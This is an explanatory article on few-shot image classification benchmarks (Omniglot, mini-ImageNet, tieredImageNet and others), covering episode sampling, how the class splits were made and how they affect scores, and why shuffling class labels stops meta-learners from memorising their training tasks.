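# Few-shot learning benchmarks (Omniglot, mini-ImageNet, Meta-Dataset): what they measure and how task construction shapes results

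## How a few-shot classification test is built and scored

Few-shot classification means sorting images or other data into classes with only a handful of labelled examples. A biologist, for instance, may have only three photographs of a rare species. Image classifiers normally learn each class from hundreds or thousands of pictures. As Snell, Swersky and Zemel point out in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), retraining a classifier on the new pictures alone would make it overfit badly, so that it matched those few examples closely but misclassified others. Researchers therefore train a model on other classes with plenty of data, then test it on new ones. Omniglot (handwritten characters), mini-ImageNet (colour photographs of animals and objects) and Meta-Dataset (ten image collections combined) are benchmarks for this ability.

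Interest in few-shot benchmarks comes partly from practical need. *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning* (Laenen and Bertinetto, 2020) notes that they also serve to validate meta-learning algorithms, which are meant to get better at learning by working through many learning problems. On that view, a good score on unfamiliar classes is evidence that a model has learned to learn. How strong that evidence is depends on how researchers build the test.

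### Episodes and class splits

A few-shot test consists of many small tasks called episodes. Each episode has N classes and two sets of images. The support set holds k labelled images of each class, the only labels the model may learn from in that episode. The query set holds other images of the same classes, which the model must classify. Random guessing scores 1/N. Such an episode is called "N-way, k-shot", so a 5-way 1-shot episode supplies five labelled images and a 20-way 5-shot episode supplies 100. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) built all its experiments around this task.

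Other papers use different terms for the same things. A table in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists the variants. Vinyals and colleagues call the query set a "batch", while Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle, who treat each episode as a miniature dataset with its own training and test parts, call it a "test dataset".

The classes in a test episode have to be new to the model, so benchmark designers divide the classes, rather than the images, into groups that do not overlap, called the class split. mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of 600 images each, and the usual split gives 64 classes to training, 16 to validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop) and 20 to testing. Meta-training is whatever a researcher does with the training classes to prepare the model, and meta-test is the evaluation on episodes from the test classes. The prefix "meta-"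 distinguishes two levels of learning: the model learns five particular classes from their support images within an episode, and it acquires the ability to learn them so quickly over the whole of meta-training, which lasted up to 60,000 one-shot episodes for Chen and colleagues.

During meta-training, the algorithm uses the query labels to compute its error and update the model, but at meta-test the labels are used only to score the model's predictions (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, 2026).

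### The standard sampler

A short program, the sampler, produces the episodes. For a test it works like this:

1. Draw N classes at random from the test split, without repeats.
2. Number them 1 to N. The numbers hold for this episode only, and a class that comes up again later will usually get a different one.
3. For each class, draw k images for the support set and then, from the images left over, a fixed number for the query set.
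4. Give the model the support images with their numbers and let it adapt in whatever way its method prescribes.
5. Have the model choose a number from 1 to N for every query image. The share of correct choices is the accuracy for the episode.
6. Start again with fresh draws, many times over, and average the accuracies.

Snell and colleagues give the sampling steps in pseudocode, and software follows them closely. The sampler in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmfewshot.classification.datasets.dataset_wrappers*, part of an open-source few-shot library, shuffles the list of classes and keeps the first N. It then draws enough images from each class for both sets and splits them between the two.

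The number of query images and test episodes varies between studies. Fifteen query images per class is the common choice, though Chen and colleagues use 16. Both they and Snell and colleagues averaged over 600 test episodes on mini-ImageNet, while Laenen and Bertinetto ran 10,000 for each of three separately trained copies of a model. The number of episodes affects the margin of error around the average. The procedure is still in use ten years on. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026), a study of satellite, crop-disease and medical images, reports 5-way results from 800 one-shot and 400 five-shot episodes, with 15 queries per class.

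Every class in an episode gets the same number of support images, which rarely happens outside a benchmark. Classes are also drawn without regard to how similar they are, so one episode may contain five kinds of animal and the next five unrelated things.

### One episode, worked through

OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmfewshot.classification.datasets.mini_imagenet* lists the 20 test classes of mini-ImageNet, which include the nematode, the dalmatian, the king crab, the malamute and the golden retriever. Suppose the sampler draws these five for a 5-way 1-shot episode. The model receives one photograph of a nematode marked 1, one of a dalmatian marked 2, and so on up to a golden retriever marked 5. It must then assign one of these five numbers to each of 75 unlabelled photographs, 15 from each class. Random guessing would get about 15 right, a chance level of 20%.

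In an invented example, a model correctly classifies 13 of the nematodes, 12 of the king crabs, 8 of the dalmatians, and 6 each of the malamutes and golden retrievers. That makes 45 out of 75, so the episode contributes 60% to the average. This score doesn't show that most of the errors were on dogs. It also doesn't show that the 64 training classes include the boxer, the French bulldog, the komondor and the Tibetan mastiff, so a model can train on 2,400 pictures of dogs before it is tested on new breeds.

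Twenty test classes can form 15,504 different sets of five. With 600 images per class, each set allows 600⁵ one-shot support sets, or about 78 trillion. An evaluation of 600 episodes therefore samples a tiny fraction of the possible episodes. However, all the episodes draw on the same 20 classes, and each class appears in about a quarter of the episodes.

### Four ways to use a support set

Methods differ in step 4 of the sampler. The four below recur throughout the literature, and *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes them together. Each contains a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Good training places the embeddings of images from the same class close together, and may do so even for classes not used in training.

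**Matching Networks**, the method of Vinyals and colleagues, hold a weighted vote. The model compares the query image with every support image, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and gives each class the total weight of its support images:

$$P(y = c \mid \hat{x}, S) = \sum_{i} a(\hat{x}, x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the query image, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the support images and their labels, and $a$ is the weight. The bracket equals 1 when support image $i$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The support labels therefore act as weighted votes, and the network's parameters do not change. The weights are the cosines of the angles between the query embedding and each support embedding, passed through a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total). Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, even a perfect match against four exact opposites gets a weight of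 only about 0.65 in a 5-way 1-shot episode. Chen and colleagues multiplied the cosines by a constant to widen the range, and scored 48.1% on one-shot mini-ImageNet, compared with 43.6% for an earlier implementation. They attribute the gain to the rescaling, but they also trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images, which probably helped.

Instead of taking a vote, **Prototypical Networks**, from Snell and colleagues, average the embeddings of each class's support images to get a prototype $\mathbf{c}_k$, and assign a query image to the class with the nearest prototype. The support labels are used only to group the images for averaging. With one support image per class, the prototype is that image's embedding, and the method coincides with Matching Networks if both use the same distance measure. Snell and colleagues also show that, with squared Euclidean distance, comparing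 a query with the prototypes is equivalent to applying a linear output layer whose weights $2\mathbf{c}_k$ and biases $-\|\mathbf{c}_k\|^2$ are computed directly from the support set.

**MAML**, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, does change the network's parameters. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, look for a starting point $\theta$ from which a few steps of ordinary training on a support set give a good classifier. One such step is

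$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{support}}$ measures the error on the support images and $\alpha$ is the step size. The adapted parameters $\theta'$ then classify the query images. During meta-training, the error on those queries tells the algorithm how to move $\theta$ itself, so that the next adaptation works better. On mini-ImageNet Finn and colleagues take five steps per episode in training and ten at test. The support labels enter through the error that drives the steps, and once the steps are over the model needs neither the support images nor their labels. In this standard form, the starting point is already a complete classifier with N outputs, so a MAML model can put a number on a query image before it has taken a single step. Matching and Prototypical Networks have no answer to give until they receive a support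 set.

**The plain baseline** uses no episodes until the test. In Chen and colleagues' version, the researcher trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish all 64 training classes, then discards its final layer and freezes the rest. For each test episode, the researcher adds a new five-output layer and trains only that layer on the support set for 100 iterations. A simpler variant, which Vinyals and colleagues used for comparison in 2016, gives each query image the label of the support image with the nearest embedding. Because the baseline's training doesn't resemble few-shot learning, its score must come from general-purpose image features and a quick fit to a few labels.

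### Training that imitates the test

The other three methods normally rely on episodic training, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced under the principle that "test and train conditions must match". If the test will consist of 5-way 1-shot episodes, meta-training should too, using classes from the training split. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct query labels more probable given the support set. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which is trained to label a boxer as a boxer, the network is trained to match one boxer to another when the alternatives are, say, a komondor and three other classes, and those alternatives change every episode.

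Vinyals and colleagues' results include a case where the training episodes did not match the test episodes. When they held out 118 randomly chosen classes from the full ImageNet collection, Matching Networks reached 93.2% on 5-way 1-shot episodes from those classes, compared with 87.6% for features from a conventional classifier. When they held out all the dog classes instead, Matching Networks scored slightly lower than the classifier features, 58.8% to 59.8%. They suggested that this happened because the training episodes had mixed unrelated classes, while every test episode required fine distinctions among breeds. This explanation fits the principle that training episodes should resemble test episodes, but they did not test it. They proposed training on episodes of similar classes and left the experiment for later.

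Training episodes that closely match the test do not always give the best results. Snell and colleagues found that Prototypical Networks do better on 5-way tests after training on episodes with more classes, and they used 30-way episodes for their one-shot model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on mini-ImageNet, accuracy was 47.7% with 30-way training and 44.4% with 5-way training. Snell and colleagues conjecture that the harder episodes force the model to make finer distinctions in the embedding. If so, the benefit comes from the difficulty of the episodes, and matching training to the test matters less than the usual advice to do so suggests.

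Laenen and Bertinetto go further and argue that episodes waste data when training Matching and Prototypical Networks. Neither method adjusts its parameters within an episode, so dividing a training batch into support and query images only determines which pairs of images the algorithm compares. A batch of 20 classes with 5 support and 15 query images each contains 3,800 same-class pairs, but episodic training of a Matching Network uses only the 1,500 that join a support image to a query image. Laenen and Bertinetto dropped the division and compared every image with every other. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small colour photographs, the resulting embeddings beat those from every episodic configuration they tried, and mini-ImageNet showed the same trend. The argument does not apply to MAML, whose gradient steps within each episode require a support set.

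## Omniglot, mini-ImageNet and how their classes were divided

The standard sampler works on any collection of labelled images, so a score depends heavily on which classes the collection contains and which of them its designers reserved for testing. Omniglot and mini-ImageNet supplied the classes for most early few-shot papers. Each has several versions, and the same method's score can differ by several percentage points between them.

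### Omniglot's original test

Omniglot began in cognitive science. In *One shot learning of simple visual concepts*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2011) studied how people learn a new written character from a single example, so they needed characters that most people had never seen. They took printed alphabets from the website omniglot.com and recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to copy them with a mouse. Omniglot has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Twenty people drew each character, and the software recorded both their strokes and the resulting image. The alphabets include Bengali, Cyrillic and Tagalog, as well as invented ones such as the alien alphabet from the television series *Futurama*. Each alphabet has between 14 and 55 characters, according to *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019).

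Lake and colleagues divided the data by alphabet from the start, so no test alphabet appeared in training. In 2011 they used 25 alphabets for training and 25 for testing, and drew the 20 characters of each test from different alphabets. A model built around pen strokes classified 54.9% of the drawings correctly, compared with 39.6% for a Deep Boltzmann Machine (an early kind of deep network), 15.7% for comparing raw pixels, and 5% for guessing.

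In 2013, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum introduced a different test in *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*. They changed the split to 30 training alphabets and 20 test alphabets, and took all 20 characters in a trial from the same alphabet. In each trial, the person or model sees one drawing of a new character and must find the same character among 20 drawings. This is a 20-way 1-shot episode with a single query. The test had 400 trials over ten alphabets. Each of the 40 human participants did one trial per alphabet, so nobody saw a character twice.

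The best-known results on this within-alphabet test come from the same three researchers' 2015 paper, *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time. An ordinary convolutional network, trained to tell the 964 training characters apart and then reused for its features, had an error rate of 13.5%. A Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0%. The researchers' own model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), had an error rate of 3.3%. Over 400 trials, BPL beat people by about five answers. The human error rate is also probably a little high, because the participants worked quickly and weren't rewarded for accuracy.

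BPL treats a character as a small program for moving a pen. It uses the training alphabets to learn a library of basic pen movements, how people combine them into strokes, and how strokes usually connect. Given one image of a new character, it searches for the programs most likely to have drawn it. It then adjusts those programs to fit each candidate image and picks the candidate that fits best. When the researchers removed the model's ability to build characters from several strokes, its error rate rose to 14.0%. Removing part of what it had learned from other alphabets raised the rate to 11.0%.

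### The version that machine learning adopted

Vinyals and colleagues used the same drawings for a different test. They pooled the characters of all 50 alphabets, used 1,200 for training and the other 423 for testing, and picked the characters for each episode without regard to alphabet. They also rotated the drawings by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Snell and colleagues followed the same procedure and counted each rotated character as a new class, which gives 4,800 training classes.

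Pooling characters across alphabets makes the wrong answers easier to rule out. In the original test, all 19 wrong options come from the same alphabet as the right one, whereas a pooled 20-way episode has, on average, fewer than one such option.

The random split also lets the model train on characters from the test alphabets. About three quarters of all characters go to training, so even an alphabet of 14 characters typically has ten in the training set. *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference* (2019) calls this potentially unfair, since knowing some characters of an alphabet may help with the rest. It also reports results on the original alphabet split, and warns that published results on random splits are not fairly comparable with one another.

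Rotation multiplies the number of training classes by four, but some of the new classes look the same as the originals. A plain cross, for example, is unchanged by a quarter turn but gets a new label. Snell and colleagues also included rotations in the test classes. By a simple count, nearly three in ten of their 20-way test episodes would contain at least one character together with a rotated copy of itself. This causes no trouble for most characters, but for symmetrical ones the two classes are indistinguishable.

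In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum complained that researchers had adopted "new splits and procedures that make the task easier". To measure the effect, they retrained Prototypical Networks for the original within-alphabet test. The table gives one-shot, 20-way error rates from their review.

| | Within alphabet, 30 training alphabets | Within alphabet, 5 training alphabets | Within alphabet, rotated classes added | Pooled alphabets, rotated classes added |
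|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training classes | 964 | 146 | 3,856 | 4,800 |
| People | 4.5% | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Siamese network | – | – | 8.0% | – |
| Prototypical Networks | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

Prototypical Networks made more than three times as many errors on the original test as on the pooled one. Most of that difference disappears when rotated characters are added to the training set, which suggests that the number of training classes matters more than the mixing of alphabets. However, the within-alphabet run without rotations also used 20-way training episodes instead of the code's default of 60-way, because single alphabets hold too few characters for 60-way episodes. Prototypical Networks tend to do better with more classes per training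 episode, so the difference in episode size may account for part of the gain. The remaining drop in error from 6.0% to 4.0% reflects the combined effect of easier wrong answers, the random split and 944 more training classes.

The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that looks back and forth between two images before deciding whether they match, made fewer errors than people or BPL on the within-alphabet test. It trained on rotated classes and on randomly stretched and shifted drawings. *Meta Networks* (2017) also reports a network that slightly beat the human score on the alphabet split, though it did better on the random split. Lake and colleagues' 2019 complaint is therefore about how much training neural networks need to pass the original test. Most people know one alphabet or a few, and the original split provides 30. With only five alphabets, Prototypical Networks got 30.1% of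 trials wrong, while BPL did almost as well as it had with 30.

That comparison favours BPL in one respect, because BPL learns from the stroke recordings as well as the images and its design assumes that characters consist of pen strokes. The networks had only the images and no such assumption. Lake and colleagues accept that building in this much structure is controversial, but consider it necessary so far for learning from few alphabets. The result is good evidence that knowledge of how people write reduces the training data needed for handwriting tasks. It is weaker evidence about how to learn quickly in domains where nobody can specify an equivalent of pen strokes.

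They also complain that few-shot benchmarks are too narrow. The Omniglot challenge asks a single model to classify new characters, break them into strokes, draw further examples, invent characters in the style of a given alphabet, and invent characters freely. The benchmarks took over only classification, usually in its easier form. Two years after the complaint, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) found that most published work on Omniglot classification still mixed alphabets. Meta-Dataset is an exception, since its sampler draws the characters of an Omniglot episode from one alphabet.

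### The splits of mini-ImageNet

Vinyals and colleagues created mini-ImageNet because experiments on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with about 1,200 photographs each, took a lot of engineering and computing power. They picked 100 of the classes at random, took 600 images from each and shrank them to 84 × 84 pixels. The resulting 60,000 images fit in a computer's memory, so researchers can try out ideas quickly.

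They trained on the first 80 classes and tested on the last 20. The 100 classes were chosen at random, but the published lists divide them in the order of ImageNet's identification numbers, which tend to group related things together. About half of the training classes are animals, while the test classes include a trombone, a shopping cart, a pretzel and a pineapple, but no animals. An episode of dogs, crabs and worms like the one in the worked example could not occur under this split. The split also has no validation classes.

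The usual mini-ImageNet split, with 64, 16 and 20 classes, comes from Ravi and Larochelle. They made it because Vinyals and colleagues did not initially release files describing theirs, according to the documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mini-imagenet-tools*. Snell and colleagues point out that the Ravi and Larochelle split also uses a different set of 100 classes.

Scores for Matching Networks show how this affects comparisons. All the figures below are for 5-way episodes without fine-tuning (further training on the support set). "Full context" means that the network takes the whole support set into account when computing each embedding.

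| Matching Networks version | Original split, 1-shot | Original split, 5-shot | Ravi and Larochelle split, 1-shot | Ravi and Larochelle split, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 41.2% | 56.2% | 43.4% | 51.1% |
| Full context | 44.2% | 57.0% | 43.6% | 55.3% |

The basic version gains about two points in one column and loses five in another. These differences can't be attributed to the split alone, because Ravi and Larochelle also used their own implementation. Anyone comparing a new method with Matching Networks could choose either set of figures. Vinyals and colleagues' best one-shot result, with fine-tuning, was 46.6%. Prototypical Networks scored 49.4% on the newer split. That is 2.8 points above Vinyals and colleagues' result, which used a different set of test classes, and 5.9 points above the best Matching Networks figure on the newer split.

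Copying results from paper to paper can introduce errors too. Snell and colleagues list a nearest-neighbour baseline of 28.9% on one-shot episodes and credit it to Ravi and Larochelle. Finn and colleagues, citing the same source, give 28.9% as the score of a fine-tuned baseline and 41.1% as the nearest-neighbour score. Their version is more plausible, since Vinyals and colleagues got 36.6% from nearest neighbours on their own split. If Finn and colleagues are right, ordinary classifier features were only about two and a half points behind Matching Networks, rather than the nearly 15 points shown in Snell and colleagues' table.

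Finn and colleagues credit the dataset to Ravi and Larochelle but describe a third division, with 64 training, 12 validation and 24 test classes. This is probably a mistake in the description, since Ravi and Larochelle's split has 16 validation and 20 test classes, but a reader can't be sure without the code. If the experiments did use 24 test classes, their results were measured on a partly different set of classes.

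Hugging Face's *Mini-ImageNet* is a different dataset, suited to ordinary classification rather than few-shot learning. It has 100 ImageNet classes at their original image size. It divides the images, rather than the classes, between training and test sets, so a model trained on it has already seen every test class.

### Moving the test classes further away

Neither of the two main mini-ImageNet splits was designed to keep related classes in the same set, and the more common one has dog breeds in both training and test. Later benchmarks address this by assigning broader categories, rather than individual classes, to each set.

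tieredImageNet, from Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, is a larger selection of 608 ImageNet classes. ImageNet arranges its classes in a hierarchy, and the benchmark uses 34 of the higher-level categories. As *Meta-Learning Neural Procedural Biases* (2024) describes it, 20 categories go to training, 6 to validation and 8 to testing. All the classes within a category stay together, so a model cannot train on some breeds of dog and be tested on others.

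Methods often score higher on tieredImageNet than on mini-ImageNet, even though the greater distance between tieredImageNet's training and test classes should make it harder. For example, a Prototypical Network with a 12-layer residual network reaches about 59% one-shot accuracy on tieredImageNet and 50% on mini-ImageNet. One likely reason is that tieredImageNet has 351 training classes instead of 64, and roughly twice as many images per class. Because of these other differences, comparing scores on the two benchmarks doesn't show how much the distance between training and test classes matters.

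CIFAR-FS and FC100 make a better pair for that purpose. Both reorganise CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 600 photographs each, at only 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-FS assigns individual classes to training, validation and test at random. FC100, which *TADAM* (2018) introduced, keeps each of CIFAR-100's 20 "superclasses" of five classes within a single split, to reduce the overlap in information between splits. Sixty classes from 12 superclasses go to training, and 20 classes each to validation and testing. (*TADAM* states that validation and test have five superclasses each, but 20 classes make only four.) Because both benchmarks use the same images, a method that does well on CIFAR-FS and much worse on FC100 has probably relied on related classes in training, although FC100 also has slightly fewer training classes, 60 against 64.

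### Early scores and saturation

Accuracy on pooled Omniglot was high almost from the start, and by 2018 scores on the 5-way tests were too close to separate good methods. In 2016, Vinyals and colleagues reported 98.1% for Matching Networks on 5-way 1-shot episodes, against 80.0% for nearest neighbours on classifier features and 41.7% for raw pixels. A year later, Prototypical Networks scored 98.8% and MAML 98.7% (±0.4 points), and both exceeded 99.5% on 5-way 5-shot episodes. The 20-way 1-shot test left more room for improvement. Both methods scored about 96% on it, and in 2018 a graph neural network, which compares all the images in an episode with one another, reached 97.4%.

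A high score on Omniglot did not guarantee a high score on other handwriting. When Vinyals and colleagues tested their Omniglot-trained network on MNIST's handwritten digits, giving it one example of each of the ten digits, it classified 72% correctly. The same kind of network scored 93.8% on Omniglot, even with 20 classes to choose from instead of ten.

In *OmniPrint*, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) concluded that Omniglot could hardly advance the field further because recent methods were almost perfect on it. They built a harder replacement from synthetic printed characters. Omniglot is still useful for checking that a new method works at all. Its original within-alphabet test, with five training alphabets, is also much harder than the version on which recent methods are almost perfect.

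mini-ImageNet started much lower. Matching raw pixels gets 23.0% on 5-way 1-shot episodes, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The leading one-shot scores in 2017 were 49.4% for Prototypical Networks and 48.7% for MAML, with margins of error of 0.8 and 1.8 points. So even with half the answers still wrong, the one-shot test could not separate these two methods. The 5-shot test could, at 68.2% and 63.1%.

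The point at which mini-ImageNet stopped being informative is harder to date, partly because scores also depend on the network's size and on any images used to train it before meta-training. A 2021 competition gives some indication for benchmarks of this type. Its organisers trained and tested each entry on one dataset at a time, and Ullah, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues (2022) report in *Meta-Album* that such tasks proved "well within reach" of the best methods. They responded with a collection that spans ten domains, from bacteria to aircraft, and left out ImageNet, Omniglot and CIFAR-100 to avoid giving an unfair advantage to methods developed on such familiar data.

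Researchers still use mini-ImageNet. In 2024, *Meta-Learning Neural Procedural Biases* described it and tieredImageNet as two commonly used few-shot datasets. Researchers have also applied 5-way episodes to images whose labels may be scarce in practice, such as the satellite and medical images in *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*.

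## Random class labels and why no single classifier can solve every task

The standard sampler renumbers its classes in every episode, so a model gains nothing from learning that boxers are class 1. This renumbering, called label shuffling, strongly affects what a model can learn during meta-training. Descriptions of few-shot benchmarks often omit it because it is a by-product of how most samplers draw classes.

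### How samplers shuffle labels unannounced

The open-source script *omniglotNShot.py*, which prepares Omniglot episodes, is typical. It picks N characters at random and numbers them 0, 1, 2 and so on in the order they were picked, so the numbers are random too. It also rearranges the images within an episode, but each image keeps its number.

*Sampling Few-Shot Learning Episodes*, a tutorial on recognising musical instruments by ear, uses the same method. Its example episode contains the accordion, violin, oboe, bassoon and alto saxophone, drawn in that order, so the accordion gets 0 and the alto saxophone gets 4. The tutorial stresses that each number is a position in the current episode's list. It explains that the error calculation needs this number, but doesn't mention any effect on what the model learns. Anyone who copies either sampler will shuffle labels without having decided to.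 Finn and colleagues give even less guidance. Their general definition of a classification task specifies the number of examples per class but no rule for numbering the classes.

### The original reason for shuffling

In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) deliberately shuffled the class labels. Their network has an external memory, a table of entries that it can write to and search. Each episode is a sequence of Omniglot drawings, with no separate support and query sets. The network sees a drawing, predicts its class number, and receives the correct number only with the next drawing.

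If each character kept its number throughout training, the network could do the task without the memory by "slowly learning sample-class bindings in its weights". Because the numbers change in every episode, the network has to hold a drawing in memory until its number arrives, store the two together, and look them up when the same character appears again.

A network that works this way can only guess when a character first appears, but should do well afterwards. In 5-way episodes of new characters, the network was right 36.4% of the time on a character's first appearance, 82.8% on its second and 98.1% on its tenth. The first figure is above the 20% expected from guessing because a drawing that matches nothing in memory probably belongs to a number that hasn't come up yet. Human participants reported a similar strategy and scored 34.5% on first appearances. A feedforward network, which had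 nowhere to store the pairings, stayed close to 20% through the tenth appearance.

Shuffling the labels also makes old memories harmful, because a class's label in one episode is usually wrong in the next. Santoro and colleagues therefore normally wiped the memory between episodes. When they didn't, the network learned much more slowly on 5-way episodes, although it performed well in some other conditions.

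With five possible numbers, a character gets any given number in about a fifth of its episodes. Another experiment used labels made of five letters from a to e, such as "ecdba". This gives 3,125 possible labels, nearly twice the number of characters in Omniglot, so a character rarely gets the same label twice. The strings also allowed episodes of up to 15 classes, and accuracy on a character's second appearance in an episode still approached 80% during training.

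Other researchers soon adopted the practice. *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (Mureja, Park and Yoo, 2017) gives the same reason for shuffling labels in almost the same words. *Discovering objects and their relations from entangled scene representations* (2017) extends the method to scenes, whose classes get arbitrary labels that can change between episodes.

### Mutually exclusive tasks and memorisation

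*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) describes two tasks with conflicting labels. In one, the model must output 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and the other swaps these labels. A classifier that sees only the query image gives the same answer for the same dog in both tasks, so it must be wrong in one. Tasks are mutually exclusive when no single fixed classifier can solve them all. A model that uses the support set can solve both tasks, because the labelled examples show which rule applies.

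In 5-way episodes with shuffled labels, each class gets each of the five labels equally often. A fixed classifier therefore averages 20% accuracy, however well it recognises the training classes. If each class kept the same label, a fixed classifier could score 100% in training without using the support set. Researchers call such fixed-label tasks "non-mutually-exclusive".

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this shortcut memorisation. They define complete memorisation by the condition

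$$I(\hat{y}^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0$$

Here $x^*$ is a query image, $\hat{y}^*$ is the model's prediction for it, $\mathcal{D}$ is the support set and $\theta$ is the set of weights learned in meta-training. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The condition means that, given the query image and the weights, the support set provides no further information about the prediction.

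MAML can end up in this state because its starting point is already a complete classifier. If the starting weights label every training class correctly, the error on a support set is close to zero and the gradient steps hardly change the weights. The error on the queries is also close to zero, so meta-training hardly changes the starting point. MAML still takes gradient steps on new classes, but Yin and colleagues note that a poor starting point can prevent it from learning much from a few examples.

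A model that has memorised its tasks can still do well on new photographs of the training classes, unlike a model that has overfitted in the ordinary way, but it fails on new classes. Memorisation is only a problem if the support set contains information needed for a good prediction. In few-shot classification it always does, because a photograph of a malamute doesn't show which number the sampler has given to malamutes.

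Shuffling class numbers works because the numbers are arbitrary. Yin and colleagues contrast this with a system that recommends medication, where each patient is a task and the patient's medical history is the support set. Researchers cannot randomly reassign prescriptions to symptoms, so these problems need other methods, such as regularisation or adding noise to the targets.

### How much information the support set must supply

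Mutual exclusivity is a yes-or-no property, but Rajendran and colleagues also measure, in bits, the effect of changing labels. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about a label $Y$ after seeing the image $X$. With fixed labels it is zero, because each image has only one correct label.

Rajendran and colleagues compare shuffling to encryption. The sampler picks a random key $\epsilon$ for each episode and uses it to turn every label $y$, in the support set and the query set alike, into a new label $y' = g(\epsilon, y)$. Their theorem gives the resulting uncertainty:

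$$H(Y' \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) + H(\epsilon)$$

The theorem requires that the key be independent of the images and labels, and that the mapping from $(\epsilon, x, y)$ to $(x, y')$ be one-to-one, so that an image and its new label determine the key and the old label. The probability of a pair $(x, y')$ is then $p(\epsilon)\,p(x, y)$, so the uncertainty of the new pair is the uncertainty of the old pair plus that of the key. Subtracting $H(X)$ from both sides gives the theorem.

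Suppose five classes are originally numbered 1 to 5, and the boxer is number 1. The key is a shift of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which the sampler adds to every number in the episode, going back to 1 after 5. If all five shifts are equally likely, the key carries $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. If the boxer's new label is 4, the shift must have been 3, so the mapping is one-to-one and the theorem applies. Uncertainty about a query's label rises from 0 to 2.32 bits, and the support set has to supply those 2.32 bits.

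However, those bits can come from another class's support image instead of the boxer's. A model that has memorised the original numbers can infer a shift of 3 from the komondor's new label, 5, and work out every other label. Cyclic shifts make the tasks mutually exclusive but leave most of what the model memorised useful.

The standard sampler can put the five classes in any of 120 orders, so its key carries $\log_2 120 \approx 6.91$ bits. The uncertainty about one query's label can't rise by that much, because a label with five possible values carries at most 2.32 bits. The one-to-one condition fails because 24 of the 120 orders give the boxer the number 4, so the image and label no longer identify the key. This uncertainty rises by 2.32 bits for a single query, the same as with cyclic shifts.

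Rajendran and colleagues recognise that the condition fails when the label can't hold all the extra uncertainty. They consider this unimportant in practice, because images normally have one correct label and so start with zero uncertainty. But fully permuting three or more classes breaks the condition even then. With only two classes, as in the dog and cat example, there are two orders and the theorem holds exactly, with a gain of one bit. Their claim that full permutation makes tasks mutually exclusive still stands. They support it separately by arguing that a random order makes every label equally likely, which is the greatest possible uncertainty.

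The first class's number is uncertain by 2.32 bits, and the rest of the 6.91 bits comes from the other four classes. Four numbers remain for the second class, which adds 2 bits, and the last three classes add 1.58, 1 and 0. A model that had memorised an original numbering would need the support labels of four classes to work out a full permutation, but only one to work out a cyclic shift. Full permutation therefore makes a model rely more on the support set, even though any single query is equally uncertain under both schemes.

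### Numbering classes in dataset order

Imagine a sampler that draws five of mini-ImageNet's 64 training classes at random but sorts them into dataset order before numbering them. Class 1 would get label 1 whenever it appeared, and class 64 would always get label 5. Class 32 would get label 3 whenever two of the other four classes came from the 31 before it and two from the 32 after it. The probability of this is

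$$\frac{\binom{31}{2}\binom{32}{2}}{\binom{63}{4}} = \frac{230{,}640}{595{,}665} \approx 38.7\%$$

Class 32 would get label 2 in 25.8% of its episodes, label 4 in 24.1%, and label 1 or 5 in the rest.

These tasks are mutually exclusive by definition, because class 32 has different labels in different episodes, so no fixed classifier can always be right. But a classifier that recognised each training class and assigned its most common label would be right about 51% of the time, compared with 20% if the labels were properly shuffled. A class's identity therefore leaks information about its label, though the amount varies. The label of class 32 has an entropy of about 2.0 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32, while the label of class 1 is always the same.

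The sorted sampler also permits a subtler shortcut. A model could recognise the classes in the support images, ignore their labels, and recover the numbers by putting the classes in dataset order. It would get every training query right without learning to use support labels, but it would not know the order of new classes. Its predictions would still depend on which other classes were in the support set, so it would not meet the condition for complete memorisation. Rajendran and colleagues call this broader kind of failure learner overfitting, in which a model uses the support set successfully on training tasks but in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones.

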